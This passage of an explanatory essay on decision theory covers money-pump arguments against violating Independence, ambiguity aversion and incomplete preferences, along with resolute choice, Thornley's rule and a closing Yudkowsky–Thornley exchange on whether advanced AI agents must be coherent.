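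Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve should reject this reasoning if she has to decide about all the pieces at once. With finitely many options, at least one is best, and any best option includes every piece that is worth taking whatever else she takes. With infinitely many options, there may be no best one, because taking one more piece is always better than stopping at any finite number. She should simply choose some large finite number.

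If Eve decides about one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she might commit to taking only the first million pieces. If she can't, and each choice has no influence on the others, she is right to take each piece, and she loses the Garden even though none of her choices was irrational. In the paper's words, such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Meacham (2010) disagrees in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arguing that an agent's inability to bind itself doesn't excuse a decision rule that leads to disaster.

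These cases make it harder to infer from a sure loss that an agent's preferences are flawed. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* argues that agents like Eve can be money-pumped even though nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences, and that money-pump arguments are invalid unless someone can solve such cases.

Gustafsson discusses a version with money, the Infinite Money Pump. An exploiter offers an agent an endless series of trades, each of which gives it more money. The agent can stop at any time and keep what it has, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a little extra. Each trade looks attractive to anyone who prefers more money to less, but accepting all of them means a sure loss. If that loss showed a flaw in the agent's preferences, it would be irrational to prefer more money to less.

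He replies that an agent with foresight would not accept every trade. Suppose rationality required it to. At the first trade, the agent would predict that it would accept all the others, so it would be choosing between losing money and keeping what it had. It should keep what it had, which contradicts the supposition. Gustafsson then adds the assumption that a rational agent avoids any option that might rationally lead to something worse than every rationally allowed result of the alternative. On that assumption, rationality doesn't even permit accepting every trade. He suggests, more tentatively, that the agent should refuse the first trade, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary.

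The drawback of this defence is that an agent gives up money it could certainly have had, whether it refuses the first trade or stops later, because one more trade would always have brought more. Gustafsson therefore can't treat missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality. He counts only paying for what one could have kept, which the candidate in the Upfront Money Pump still does.

The reply also relies on the fact that declining a trade ends the series, but Eve will still be offered the later pieces if she refuses one. If she predicts that she will take all the later pieces, refusing the first won't keep her in the Garden, so she may as well eat it. Her prediction that she will take every piece is therefore consistent with choosing rationally each time, so Gustafsson's contradiction doesn't arise.

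## Do agents sensitive to risk or ambiguity still face a sure loss?

An agent can rank every prospect in a single order, without circles or gaps, and still violate Independence, the axiom that mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on such an agent, because the pump requires circular preferences. Many people find violations of Independence much easier to sympathise with than the preferences of the candidate in the dean's office.

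### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known violation in 1953. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these four lotteries on the result.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Lottery 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2, because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also prefer Lottery 4 to Lottery 3, because a 10% chance of winning is nearly as good as an 11% chance and the prize is much bigger. No utility function allows both preferences. If $0 has utility 0, the first preference requires 11% of the utility of $1M to be more than 10% of the utility of $5M, and the second requires it to be less.

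In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, someone draws one ball from an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Each time, they show ambiguity aversion by choosing the bet whose chance of winning they know (one in three for red, two in three for black or yellow). No credences fit both choices, because the first suggests that red is more likely than black and the second suggests the opposite.

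Some economists think the Ellsberg choices are a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people are misapplying a rule that serves them well in ordinary life. Someone who offers you a bet with hidden odds may have arranged them against you, so it makes sense to be wary, but nobody has rigged the Ellsberg urn.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices by rejecting expected utility theory. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists this as one of three possible responses to the choices. The others are to call the choices irrational or to redescribe the outcomes so that the theory allows them, for instance by counting the regret of missing a sure million.

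### Risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility theory can explain why someone avoids risk in money or coffee only by assuming that each extra unit matters less to them than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two people who would each rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. The theory has to treat the other person as though they also valued the second cup less than the first.

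Buchak's theory describes the second person with a risk function, r, which is separate from the utility function. List the possible outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

This formula adds up the gamble in layers, as in Pruss's method. The worst outcome counts in full because the agent is sure to get at least that much. Each further improvement is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, meaning that it rises slowly at first and faster later, the agent gives disproportionately little weight to benefits that it is unlikely to get.

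A convex risk function can produce the Allais choices. Suppose r(p) = p², $1M has utility 1, and $5M has utility 2. Lottery 1 is worth 1 and Lottery 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent chooses the sure $1M. Lottery 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and Lottery 4 is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so it chooses the chance of $5M.

The sure-loss arguments are easier to follow with a simpler agent, whose utility equals its money in millions of dollars. Its risk function r is convex, with r(1/3) = 0.2, r(1/2) = 0.3, r(2/3) = 0.4 and r(1) = 1. This agent values its second million as much as its first, so its caution can't be explained by losses getting worse as they add up, as it can for the agent with $100 and logarithmic utility.

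### Refusing each ticket but wanting the pair

Suppose a ticket pays $1M if a fair coin lands heads. The ticket guarantees nothing and has a one-half chance of paying $1M, so the agent values it at r(1/2) × $1M = 0.3 × $1M = $300,000. The agent also values a ticket that pays $1M on tails at $300,000. The two tickets together are certain to pay $1M, so the agent values the pair at $1M.

If each ticket costs $400,000, the agent will refuse either one alone but buy both together for $800,000. If a seller offers the tickets separately and the agent judges each offer as if it were the only one, the agent will buy neither and miss a certain profit of $200,000.

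The price form of the package principle fails here because the bundle is worth $400,000 more than the sum of its parts, but the acceptability form still holds for this agent. When r is convex and utility is linear in money, a bundle of bets is never worth less than the sum of its parts, so bets that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together. A bettor therefore can't make a Dutch book out of bets that the agent would accept one at a time. With these tickets, the bettor can only show that the agent turns down bets that would have made it money.

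Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a missed gain of this kind to argue against the view that an agent's credence can be a range instead of a single number. He describes two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. An agent who takes both bets gains $5 whatever happens.

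An agent that values money linearly and has a single credence will want Bet A if its credence in rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so it will always want at least one of them. But suppose its credence is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Each bet then seems optional, so the agent may refuse both. Elga finds refusing both absurd for an agent that cares only about money and knows that both offers are coming. He admits he has no further argument and asks readers to picture the case vividly. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can choose reasonably over time.

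Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, corrects the paper's claim that an agent could refuse both bets if it followed the maxmin rule, which values each option by its lowest expected utility across the range of credences. The claim is wrong if the agent looks ahead. Such an agent would accept Bet B after accepting Bet A, to cover its possible loss, but would refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to a certain gain of $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent accepts both bets.

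The same reasoning protects the agent with the coin tickets. Once it has the heads ticket, the tails ticket raises the value of its holdings from $300,000 to $1M, so it will pay $400,000 for it. If it knows that both tickets will be on sale, it buys the first so that the second is worth buying. It misses the $200,000 gain only if it doesn't expect the second offer.

Unexpected offers can cause the same problem for an expected-utility maximiser. If the agent with $100 and logarithmic utility were unexpectedly offered the two $20 tickets, one after the other at $9.60 each, it would refuse both and miss a certain gain of 80 cents.

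Forgoing a gain is therefore a less serious failing than paying and getting nothing in return. An agent that misses a profit still has everything it started with. And in the Infinite Money Pump, even an agent with ordinary preferences misses a sure gain wherever it stops. To show that violating Independence leads to exploitation, we need a case in which the agent knowingly pays and gets nothing in return.

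### Paying to block a swap

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives such a case, the Independence Money Pump. It works on the agent with the coin tickets because the agent has the following preferences.

| Option with $1M prize | Value | Option with $3M prize | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M for certain | 1 | One-in-two chance of $3M | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Two-in-three chance of $1M | 0.4 | One-in-three chance of $3M | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |

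Like the person who violates Independence in Gustafsson's example, the agent prefers the certain $1M in the first row but prefers the chance of $3M in the second, where both options might pay nothing.

Suppose the agent has a contract that pays nothing if a die shows 5 or 6. If the die shows 1 to 4, someone tosses a coin, and the contract pays $3M on heads. The agent has a one-in-three chance of $3M overall, so the contract is worth 0.6.

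An exploiter announces that if the die shows 1 to 4, he will offer the agent $1M for the contract before the coin toss. The agent can pay him a fee now to cancel this offer.

The agent starts from the last choice. If the die has shown 1 to 4, it will choose between a certain $1M, which it values at 1, and a one-in-two chance of $3M, which it values at 0.9. It will take the $1M. So if it doesn't pay the fee, it has a two-in-three chance of ending up with $1M, which is worth only 0.4 to it now. If it pays, it keeps the contract, which is worth 0.6 minus the fee. It will therefore pay any fee below 0.2, or $200,000.

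The agent could have kept the contract for free by refusing to pay and then turning down the swap. The table compares the results for a fee of $150,000.

| | Die shows 5–6 | 1–4, then heads | 1–4, then tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the fee | −$150,000 | $2.85M | −$150,000 |
| Refuses the fee, takes the swap | $0 | $1M | $1M |
| Refuses the fee and the swap | $0 | $3M | $0 |

The first row is $150,000 worse than the third in every column. An expected-utility maximiser with the same linear utility wouldn't pay, because it would value the coin toss at $1.5M and could predict that it would turn down the swap.

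As with the Upfront Money Pump, rejecting the package principle doesn't protect the agent, because it only compares whole prospects. The agent also doesn't change its mind along the way, since it always prefers a guaranteed $1M to a coin toss for $3M. But the $1M is guaranteed only after the die lands on 1 to 4. The pump relies on the same premises as the other sequential pumps, including the assumption that after the roll the agent ignores what it would have received on a 5 or 6.

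### A pump for the original choices

The Independence Money Pump works only against an agent that clearly prefers one option in the first pair and the other in the second. People who make the Allais choices may not have such preferences. A certain $1M becomes Lottery 3 when mixed with an 89% chance of $0, and a 10-in-11 chance of $5M becomes Lottery 4 when mixed the same way. If someone has no preference between the two unmixed prospects, the pump doesn't work against them.

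Gustafsson therefore offers a second pump. The agent begins with a coin toss that gives it Lottery 3 on heads and Lottery 2 on tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to replace Lottery 3 with Lottery 4, or Lottery 2 with Lottery 1, for $2. The agent will accept either trade, assuming its preferences are strong enough to outweigh the $2 charge.

Before the toss, though, the swaps don't change the agent's chances of winning each prize. A coin toss between Lotteries 2 and 3 gives a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does a toss between Lotteries 1 and 4. The agent can foresee that it will pay $2 for the swaps, so if the exploiter offers to leave it alone for $1, it accepts. It could have kept its original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

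The same method works for the Ellsberg choices. Suppose the agent gets the bet on red or yellow if the coin lands heads and the bet on black if it lands tails. It would pay to swap the bet on red or yellow for the bet on black or yellow, and the bet on black for the bet on red. Whatever the ball's colour, the agent has a 50% chance of winning $100 with or without the swaps.

This argument assumes that the agent prefers one gamble to another if both give the same chances of the same prizes but the second costs more. An agent that is merely cautious should be able to accept this, and Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts an even stronger principle. The argument also uses a coin with known chances and treats the unknown mix of balls as an unknown probability. This matters for an agent that is averse to ambiguity, because some theories of ambiguity aversion don't represent the agent's uncertainty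 with probabilities in this way.

Representing an agent by expected utility also requires a stronger form of Independence than the first money pump supports. It rules out an agent that prefers one prospect to another but becomes indifferent once both are mixed with a third. To extend the argument to this agent, Gustafsson also assumes Completeness and Transitivity, and that making one possible result of a gamble slightly worse makes the whole gamble worse.

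### A reversal that the agent can foresee

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, published in January, avoid probabilities altogether by stating their assumptions as preferences between bets. Take two claims: H, that a fair coin will land heads, and U, that there is extraterrestrial life. The agent knows the chance of H but has little idea how to judge U. With the same prizes in every bet, it has two preferences:

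1. It prefers a bet on H to a bet on U.
2. It prefers a bet against H to a bet against U.

An agent that follows Buchak's theory never has both preferences, because if it is more confident of H than of U, it is less confident that H is false than that U is false. This argument therefore doesn't apply to the agent with the coin tickets, although the Independence Money Pump still works on it.

Now suppose the agent will learn whether H and U have the same truth value, but not whether either is true. Each bet wins in two of the four possible cases.

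| | Both true | Both false | Only H true | Only U true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on H | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Bet on U | Wins | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| Bet against H | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| Bet against U | Loses | Wins | Wins | Loses |

The main assumption of the proof is Learning Elimination, the principle that once an agent has learned something, its preferences between bets depend only on what the bets pay in the cases that are still possible. In Elga and Gustafsson's example, a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500, and you learn that it was either 5 or 18. To compare two tickets, you need to know only what each pays on those two numbers.

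If the agent learns that H and U have the same truth value, only the first two columns remain. The bets on H and on U then win in the same case, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between the bets against H and against U.

If the agent learns that they are different, only the last two columns remain. It may then like the bet on U at least as much as the bet on H, in which case its original preference for the bet on H disappears whichever answer it hears.

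Otherwise, it still prefers the bet on H to the bet on U. In these two columns, the bet against U wins exactly when the bet on H does, and the bet against H wins exactly when the bet on U does. The agent must therefore prefer the bet against U to the bet against H, which reverses the second of its original preferences. If it had learned that the truth values were the same, it would have been indifferent between these two bets. So there is always a pair of bets where the agent prefers one now but knows it will like the other at least as much after either answer.

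This can happen to an agent that uses the maxmin rule. Suppose its credence in extraterrestrial life ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, it considers the coin unrelated, and each bet is a ticket that pays $100 if it wins. The agent values the ticket on heads at $50 and the ticket on life at $40. If it learns that heads and life are either both true or both false, heads becomes exactly as likely as life, so its credence in heads spreads to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the value of the heads ticket falls to $40. If it learns that exactly one of them is true, heads becomes as likely as there being no life. That credence also ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so the ticket's value again falls to $40. Philosophers call this spreading "dilation".

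### From the reversal to a payment

Suppose this agent has the heads ticket but owes $1 on it, so its position is worth $49. An exploiter says he will reveal whether the two truth values match and then offer to take over the ticket and the debt in exchange for a ticket on life. The agent can pay him another $1 to leave without revealing anything.

After either answer, the agent will value the heads ticket with its debt at $39 and the ticket on life at $40, so it will swap. If it doesn't pay now, it therefore expects to end up with the ticket on life, which it values at $40. If it pays, it values its position at $48. So it pays, and it would have paid up to $9. It could have kept the heads ticket with only the original $1 debt by refusing every offer.

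The debt is there because the agent might be merely indifferent between the two tickets after hearing the answer. The extra dollar gives it a reason to swap.

In general, the step from reversal to payment assumes that the agent would keep its preference even if acting on it carried some small charge. This excludes agents that consider ambiguity only to break exact ties, but Elga and Gustafsson note that these agents can behave just like expected-utility maximisers. Agents that don't look ahead also face a sure loss. An agent that starts with a ticket on life and a $1 bonus will trade them for the heads ticket with the $1 debt. Once it has heard the answer, it will trade that for a ticket on life without the bonus.

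Earlier arguments against ambiguity aversion needed stronger assumptions:

- Teddy Seidenfeld's result from 1988 applies to agents that can compare lotteries with given probabilities. It also needs the agent to trust itself even after an irrational choice, which Elga and Gustafsson's pump, like the Upfront Money Pump, does not.
- The example of a dominated choice in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's work, which they published in 2009, involves an agent that ignores how its later preferences will differ. They accept that looking ahead lets the agent avoid such choices. In Elga and Gustafsson's pump, looking ahead is what leads it to pay.
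- Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed in 1993 that, under a modified set of standard axioms, ambiguity-averse agents sometimes want to depart from their earlier plans. One of the axioms says that which of two events an agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. The new argument doesn't need it.

Ellsberg denied that ambiguity aversion amounts to "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson reply that, under very general conditions, it does. Their conclusion that ambiguity aversion is irrational depends on the assumption that paying in a money pump is a sign of irrationality, and they acknowledge that the many objections to this assumption need answers.

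### What a defender has to give up

One response is to accept that the agent pays but deny that this is a fault. Siniscalchi defends this view in *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. Expected utility theory has two properties he finds attractive. One, which he calls consequentialism, is in effect decision-tree separability. The other is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent remains willing to carry out the plan it originally thought best. No theory can have both properties and also allow every form of ambiguity aversion, so Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency.

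On this view, the agent pays the $1 for commitment. It doesn't mind learning how the coin relates to extraterrestrial life, and it would listen to the answer for free if it could promise to keep the heads ticket. It pays because it can't make that promise and knows that hearing the answer would lead it to swap. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider paying to avoid free information absurd, but Siniscalchi replies that no basic rule of rationality requires everyone to share their discomfort.

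This defence explains why the agent pays, but not why it should need protection from its own later choice. In Rabinowicz's brainwashing case, the person had a good reason to distrust their future opinions. Here, the agent's preferences change only because it learns the true answer to a question, and it thinks its later preferences will be the right response to that answer.

A defender could instead reject Completeness, since the proof assumes that the agent can compare the bets both before and after learning the answer. But the agent would then have preferential gaps, and Gustafsson has a separate money pump against agents with such gaps.

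Rejecting Learning Elimination would also block the proof, but the lottery example makes this hard to defend. Once you know that the number was 5 or 18, what a ticket would have paid on number 300 seems irrelevant. The Ellsberg choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to Independence, but that isn't enough reason to reject Learning Elimination. The sure-thing principle concerns preferences before any learning takes place, and several theories that reject it, including Buchak's, are compatible with Learning Elimination.

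A more promising option is to let the agent's preferences depend on its earlier plans as well as on what it has learned. An agent that had planned to keep the heads ticket would then keep it after either answer and have no reason to pay. The agent with the die contract could avoid its fee in the same way, by planning before the roll to turn down the million and then doing so. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent may let money it has already spent affect its later choices.

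## Can an agent avoid the loss by letting its past choices count?

The agent with the die contract pays a fee because it expects to swap the contract for $1M if the die shows 1 to 4. It could instead make a plan before the roll and keep to it. With a fee of $150,000, it has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Value before the roll |
|---|---|
| Pay the fee | 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 |
| Refuse the fee, take the swap | 0.4 |
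| Refuse the fee and the swap | 0.6 |

An agent that picked the best of these plans and carried it out would keep its contract and pay nothing. But after the roll, it would have to turn down $1M that an agent with the same preferences and no plan would take.

An agent that lets its past choices count has to reject decision-tree separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters to its choice. It has to treat each choice as part of a plan, and let the risks it has run and the offers it has refused affect what it does next. Gustafsson's money pumps for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence all rely on separability, so an agent that can reasonably reject it has an answer to all of them.

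### Risks the agent has already run

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that people who violate Independence have no reason to accept separability. For them, the value of an outcome depends on what might have happened instead, and separability would require them to stop caring about what might have happened as soon as it became impossible. In Machina's view, a risk that someone has run is like a meal they have eaten, which is in the past but can still affect what they want now.

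His best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The coin lands in her daughter's favour, but her son argues that she should toss again, because she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance. If she ignored the first toss, she would have the same reason to toss again every time and would never hand over the treat.

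A defender of separability can handle the example of the mother by describing the outcomes in more detail, as with the hospital that had one kidney for two patients. "My daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" may be the best outcome the mother can still reach.

The agent with the die contract is harder to defend. Two copies of it could each face a choice between a certain $1M and a coin toss for $3M. One copy has just watched a die land on 2, when a 5 or 6 would have left it with nothing, while the other has never rolled a die. On Machina's view, the copy that rolled the die may take the coin toss while the other takes the million, even though both face the same possibilities. The mother can explain why the earlier toss matters by saying that her son had a fair chance. The agent's only explanation is that ignoring the die roll would have cost it money.

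It is also unclear how far back such an agent should look. If a roll one minute ago can change what it wants, so can a risk it ran last year, and nobody could predict its choices without knowing its whole history.

### Resolute choice

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a more practical idea, resolute choice. As Sami Petersen describes it in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the agent picks the plan it likes best, assuming it will carry the plan out, and then does so even where it would by then prefer something else. AI researchers often discuss an informal version called "updatelessness".

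The case for resolute choice is that it leaves agents better off by their own standards. In the Upfront Money Pump, a candidate who looks ahead pays $20 to keep contract A. A resolute candidate plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and ends up with the same contract and $20 more.

Gustafsson thinks this stops sounding plausible once someone explains what happens at offer 3, where the candidate has A and could swap it for C, which they prefer. He finds six explanations in the literature.

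| Approach | What the candidate does at offer 3 |
|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | Prefers C but keeps A |
| Revision | Keeps A, having changed their preferences to favour it |
| Constraint | Keeps A, having lost the ability to take C |
| Second-order | Prefers C, but keeps A out of a further preference for being steadfast |
| Fine-grained | Prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having abandoned it" |
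| Conservative | Takes C, because they keep to a plan only if they don't prefer to abandon it |

Gustafsson considers the counter-preferential approach, on which an agent follows its plan against its current preference, irrational. An agent's preferences between final outcomes already reflect everything it cares about, so it has no further reason to follow the plan. A defender might say that the plan has saved the candidate $20. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan at offer 1, when the alternative was paying, but at offer 3 the alternative is C, which the candidate prefers.

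The best reply is to judge an agent's whole way of choosing instead of its separate choices. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he can tell that you will pay him when you reach town. Once there, you will prefer to keep your money. If you always act on your current preference, he will leave you in the desert. So you can clearly benefit from being resolute. But Gustafsson could accept this and still say that paying in town is irrational, because an agent can sometimes benefit from being one that will later act irrationally.

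On the revision approach, the candidate comes to prefer A to everything else on offer, so no other option tempts them. Gustafsson answers that if they had to replace their old preferences to escape the loss, something was probably wrong with those preferences, so escaping this way supports the money-pump argument.

He also argues that this candidate isn't in the original situation, because adopting a plan that changes your preferences is an option at offer 1 that the pump didn't include. If we add that option, we can also attach a cost high enough to make it unattractive, and the candidate then faces the original pump again.

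A defender could say that people often form a preference only when they have to choose, so there may be no old preference to replace. This doesn't help the candidate, who has definite preferences from the start. It might help someone with preferential gaps, but Gustafsson distinguishes a gap from a comparison the person hasn't yet made. Someone has a gap only if, after comparing the two options, they would still neither prefer one nor rank them as equal.

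The revision approach is also little use to anyone who doubts that advanced AI systems will become coherent, because it holds that agents should rewrite the preferences that cost them money. Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would do this.

**Removing options.** Someone who plans to refuse an offer can normally still accept it, so Gustafsson finds it implausible that adopting a plan makes the candidate unable to take C. A computer program may be different, since it could delete its own ability to accept. But deleting that ability is again an extra option, and doing so could have drawbacks.

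A money-pump argument needs only one possible situation in which binding itself would be too burdensome for the agent. But someone predicting how much an AI system will actually lose would want to know how often such situations arise, and software may usually be able to bind itself easily.

An agent might have a second-order preference for sticking to its plans, or for not being exploited, that outweighs its other preferences. Gustafsson replies that an agent's overall preferences include everything it cares about, and the axioms already apply to those. This leads to the fine-grained approach, which includes the plan in the description of each outcome.

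He then asks why the candidate would care at offer 3 about a plan they made at offer 1. Any reasons they had for the plan no longer apply, and he doesn't think having decided something is a reason in itself. He treats a preference for not being money-pumped the same way, because by offer 3 any chance they missed is a sunk cost.

A defender can point out that the candidate only has to refuse offer 1, when no cost is sunk yet. Gustafsson answers that a candidate who refuses offer 1 can no longer be exploited, so they will follow their ordinary preferences from then on and accept B at offer 2. Because they can foresee this at offer 1, they already know that they won't keep A for free, and should treat that opportunity as lost.

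This objection depends on a claim about what it is rational to care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that purely formal decision theory makes no such claims. People seem to care about keeping their resolutions, and this isn't obviously a mistake. A designer could also build an AI system that cared about keeping to its plans, whether or not philosophers considered that rational.

An agent that takes the conservative approach keeps to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. This doesn't help the candidate, who prefers C at offer 3 and so takes it. The approach is useful only when an agent has no preference between following its plan and abandoning it, which is often true of agents with preferential gaps.

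### Each trade, but not both

In an example from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They don't prefer either one, and they still don't when a dollar is added to the egg, so they have a preferential gap.

Suppose they have the egg, and a dealer announces that he will first offer them the album for the egg, and then offer the egg back for the album and $1. They don't prefer the egg to the album, so they may make the first trade. They don't prefer the album to the egg minus $1, so they may make the second. If they make both, they end up with the egg they started with and $1 less.

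Like the traveller with two bets and one bus fare, the owner of the egg can accept either trade but shouldn't accept both. The reason is different because the traveller could put a value on each bet and on the pair, while the owner can't put the egg and the album on a single scale and so has no values to add.

The dealer can't rely on a profit either. The owner might stop after the first trade, and the dealer would then have swapped an album for an egg, a trade he may not have wanted. Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing because the agent's preferences never require it to go along, and he doesn't consider it a plausible way to exploit anyone.

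### A rule for agents with gaps

Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option they prefer less than one they previously turned down. Someone who trades the egg for the album has turned down the egg. They prefer the egg to the egg minus $1, so under this rule they keep the album rather than buy the egg back for $1.

Following the rule doesn't mean acting against a preference here, since they never preferred the egg minus $1 to the album. Thornley proves that this is true in general, provided that:

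- the agent's strict preferences are transitive,
- it knows in advance what it will be offered, and
- it can use backward induction.

To see why, suppose an agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could force it to act against a preference only by excluding Y when the agent prefers Y to Z. The rule excludes Y only if the agent prefers X to Y, in which case, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z. But an agent that looks ahead wouldn't have turned down X to choose between two options it liked less.

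The proof fails for the candidate in the Upfront Money Pump, whose preferences form a cycle. By offer 3 they have turned down B, which they prefer to C, so the rule stops them from taking C. They keep A without paying, but they act against their preference for C over A. The rule therefore lets agents with gaps in their preferences avoid the loss without acting against any preference, while agents with cyclic preferences still have to act against one, which Gustafsson calls irrational.

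Petersen gives a formal version called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given its preferences among its remaining options. It then discards any that were strictly worse than another plan it could have followed earlier, and may follow any plan that remains. For example, after the swap for the album, keeping the album and buying back the egg are both acceptable. But buying back the egg was worse than never trading, so the agent discards that plan.

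Petersen asks for more than protection from forced losses. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it also never happens to choose a sure loss or miss a sure gain. He then proves that the rule makes agents with gaps invulnerable under each of the usual theories of how to choose over time:

- When nothing is uncertain, the agent can simply look ahead, pick an acceptable plan and reconsider at every step. It will never end up with something worse than another result it could have had.
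- The same method works under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- If the agent uses a form of backward induction that considers each way of breaking a tie, it doesn't need that restriction.
- Resolute agents need no separate proof, because they never carry out a plan that was worse than another from the start.

These theorems require that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. This condition is weaker than full transitivity, but it still excludes the coffee drinker who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one. The proofs also assume that the agent has stable preferences, exact credences and finitely many plans. Under uncertainty, the value of a plan is calculated by averaging over its possible results, so the theorems' guarantee doesn't extend to agents that violate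 Independence, such as the one with the die contract.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson has a money pump meant to force agents with gaps in their preferences to pay. Suppose the egg's owner knows that the dealer will make the following offers, and that accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep the egg | Egg, $1 poorer | Offer 2 |
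| 2. Pay $2 to keep the egg | Egg, $2 poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4. Swap the egg and $1 for the album | Album, $1 poorer | Egg for free |

We start at the end again. At offer 4, the owner has a gap between the two results, so they might choose either.

At offer 3, accepting gives them the album. Declining might leave them with the album minus $1, which is worse, or with the egg, which they don't prefer to the album, so they accept.

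At offer 2, they are choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album. They have a gap here too and might choose either.

At offer 1, accepting leaves them with the egg minus $1. Declining might leave them with the egg minus $2, which is worse, or with the album, which they don't prefer. So they pay $1, although they could have kept the egg for free by declining every offer.

The reasoning at offers 1 and 3 uses a principle of precaution, which Gustafsson supports with the dealer's simpler pair of trades. Suppose the owner makes both trades and loses $1. Paying for what they could have kept is irrational, so at least one of the trades must have been irrational. It can't have been the second, because the egg was already gone and the owner had no preference between the remaining options. The first trade was therefore irrational. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend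 on what the agent actually does later, so the first trade is irrational even if the owner stops there and keeps the album.

An owner who follows Thornley's rule has no reason to pay $1 at offer 1, because they can predict that declining won't lead to a loss. If they decline, they won't pay $2 at offer 2, which they like even less than paying $1. If they decline the album at offer 3, they won't pay $1 extra for it at offer 4. They end up with the egg or the album and lose nothing.

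Gustafsson doesn't think it helps for someone to be certain that they will break ties in a way that avoids the loss. If they broke this tie-breaking rule, the resulting sequence of choices would still be irrational, and by separability the last choice couldn't be the irrational one. At offer 4, for example, the only thing wrong with paying $1 for the album is that they could have had it for free at offer 3. That is no longer possible, so he sees nothing irrational in paying.

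The dispute therefore depends on separability. A defender of the rule can say that someone who breaks it at offer 4 makes their mistake there, because they know what they have just turned down. Separability rules out this answer, but it is harder to insist on separability here than against the candidate. The candidate had to give up something they preferred for the sake of a plan, whereas the owner of the egg has to break a tie somehow and can use the past to do so without giving up anything they prefer. Gustafsson's argument also shows at most that rationality permits the owner to break the rule, while someone predicting an AI system's behaviour wants to know whether the system will break it.

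### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Thornley debated the rule online. Yudkowsky said that if an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump. He didn't expect the agent to object, because it had no preference between them. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would object to exactly the swaps that completed the pump.

Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but never chose something worse than it could have had. Without such an example, he said, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison because we can describe it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete.

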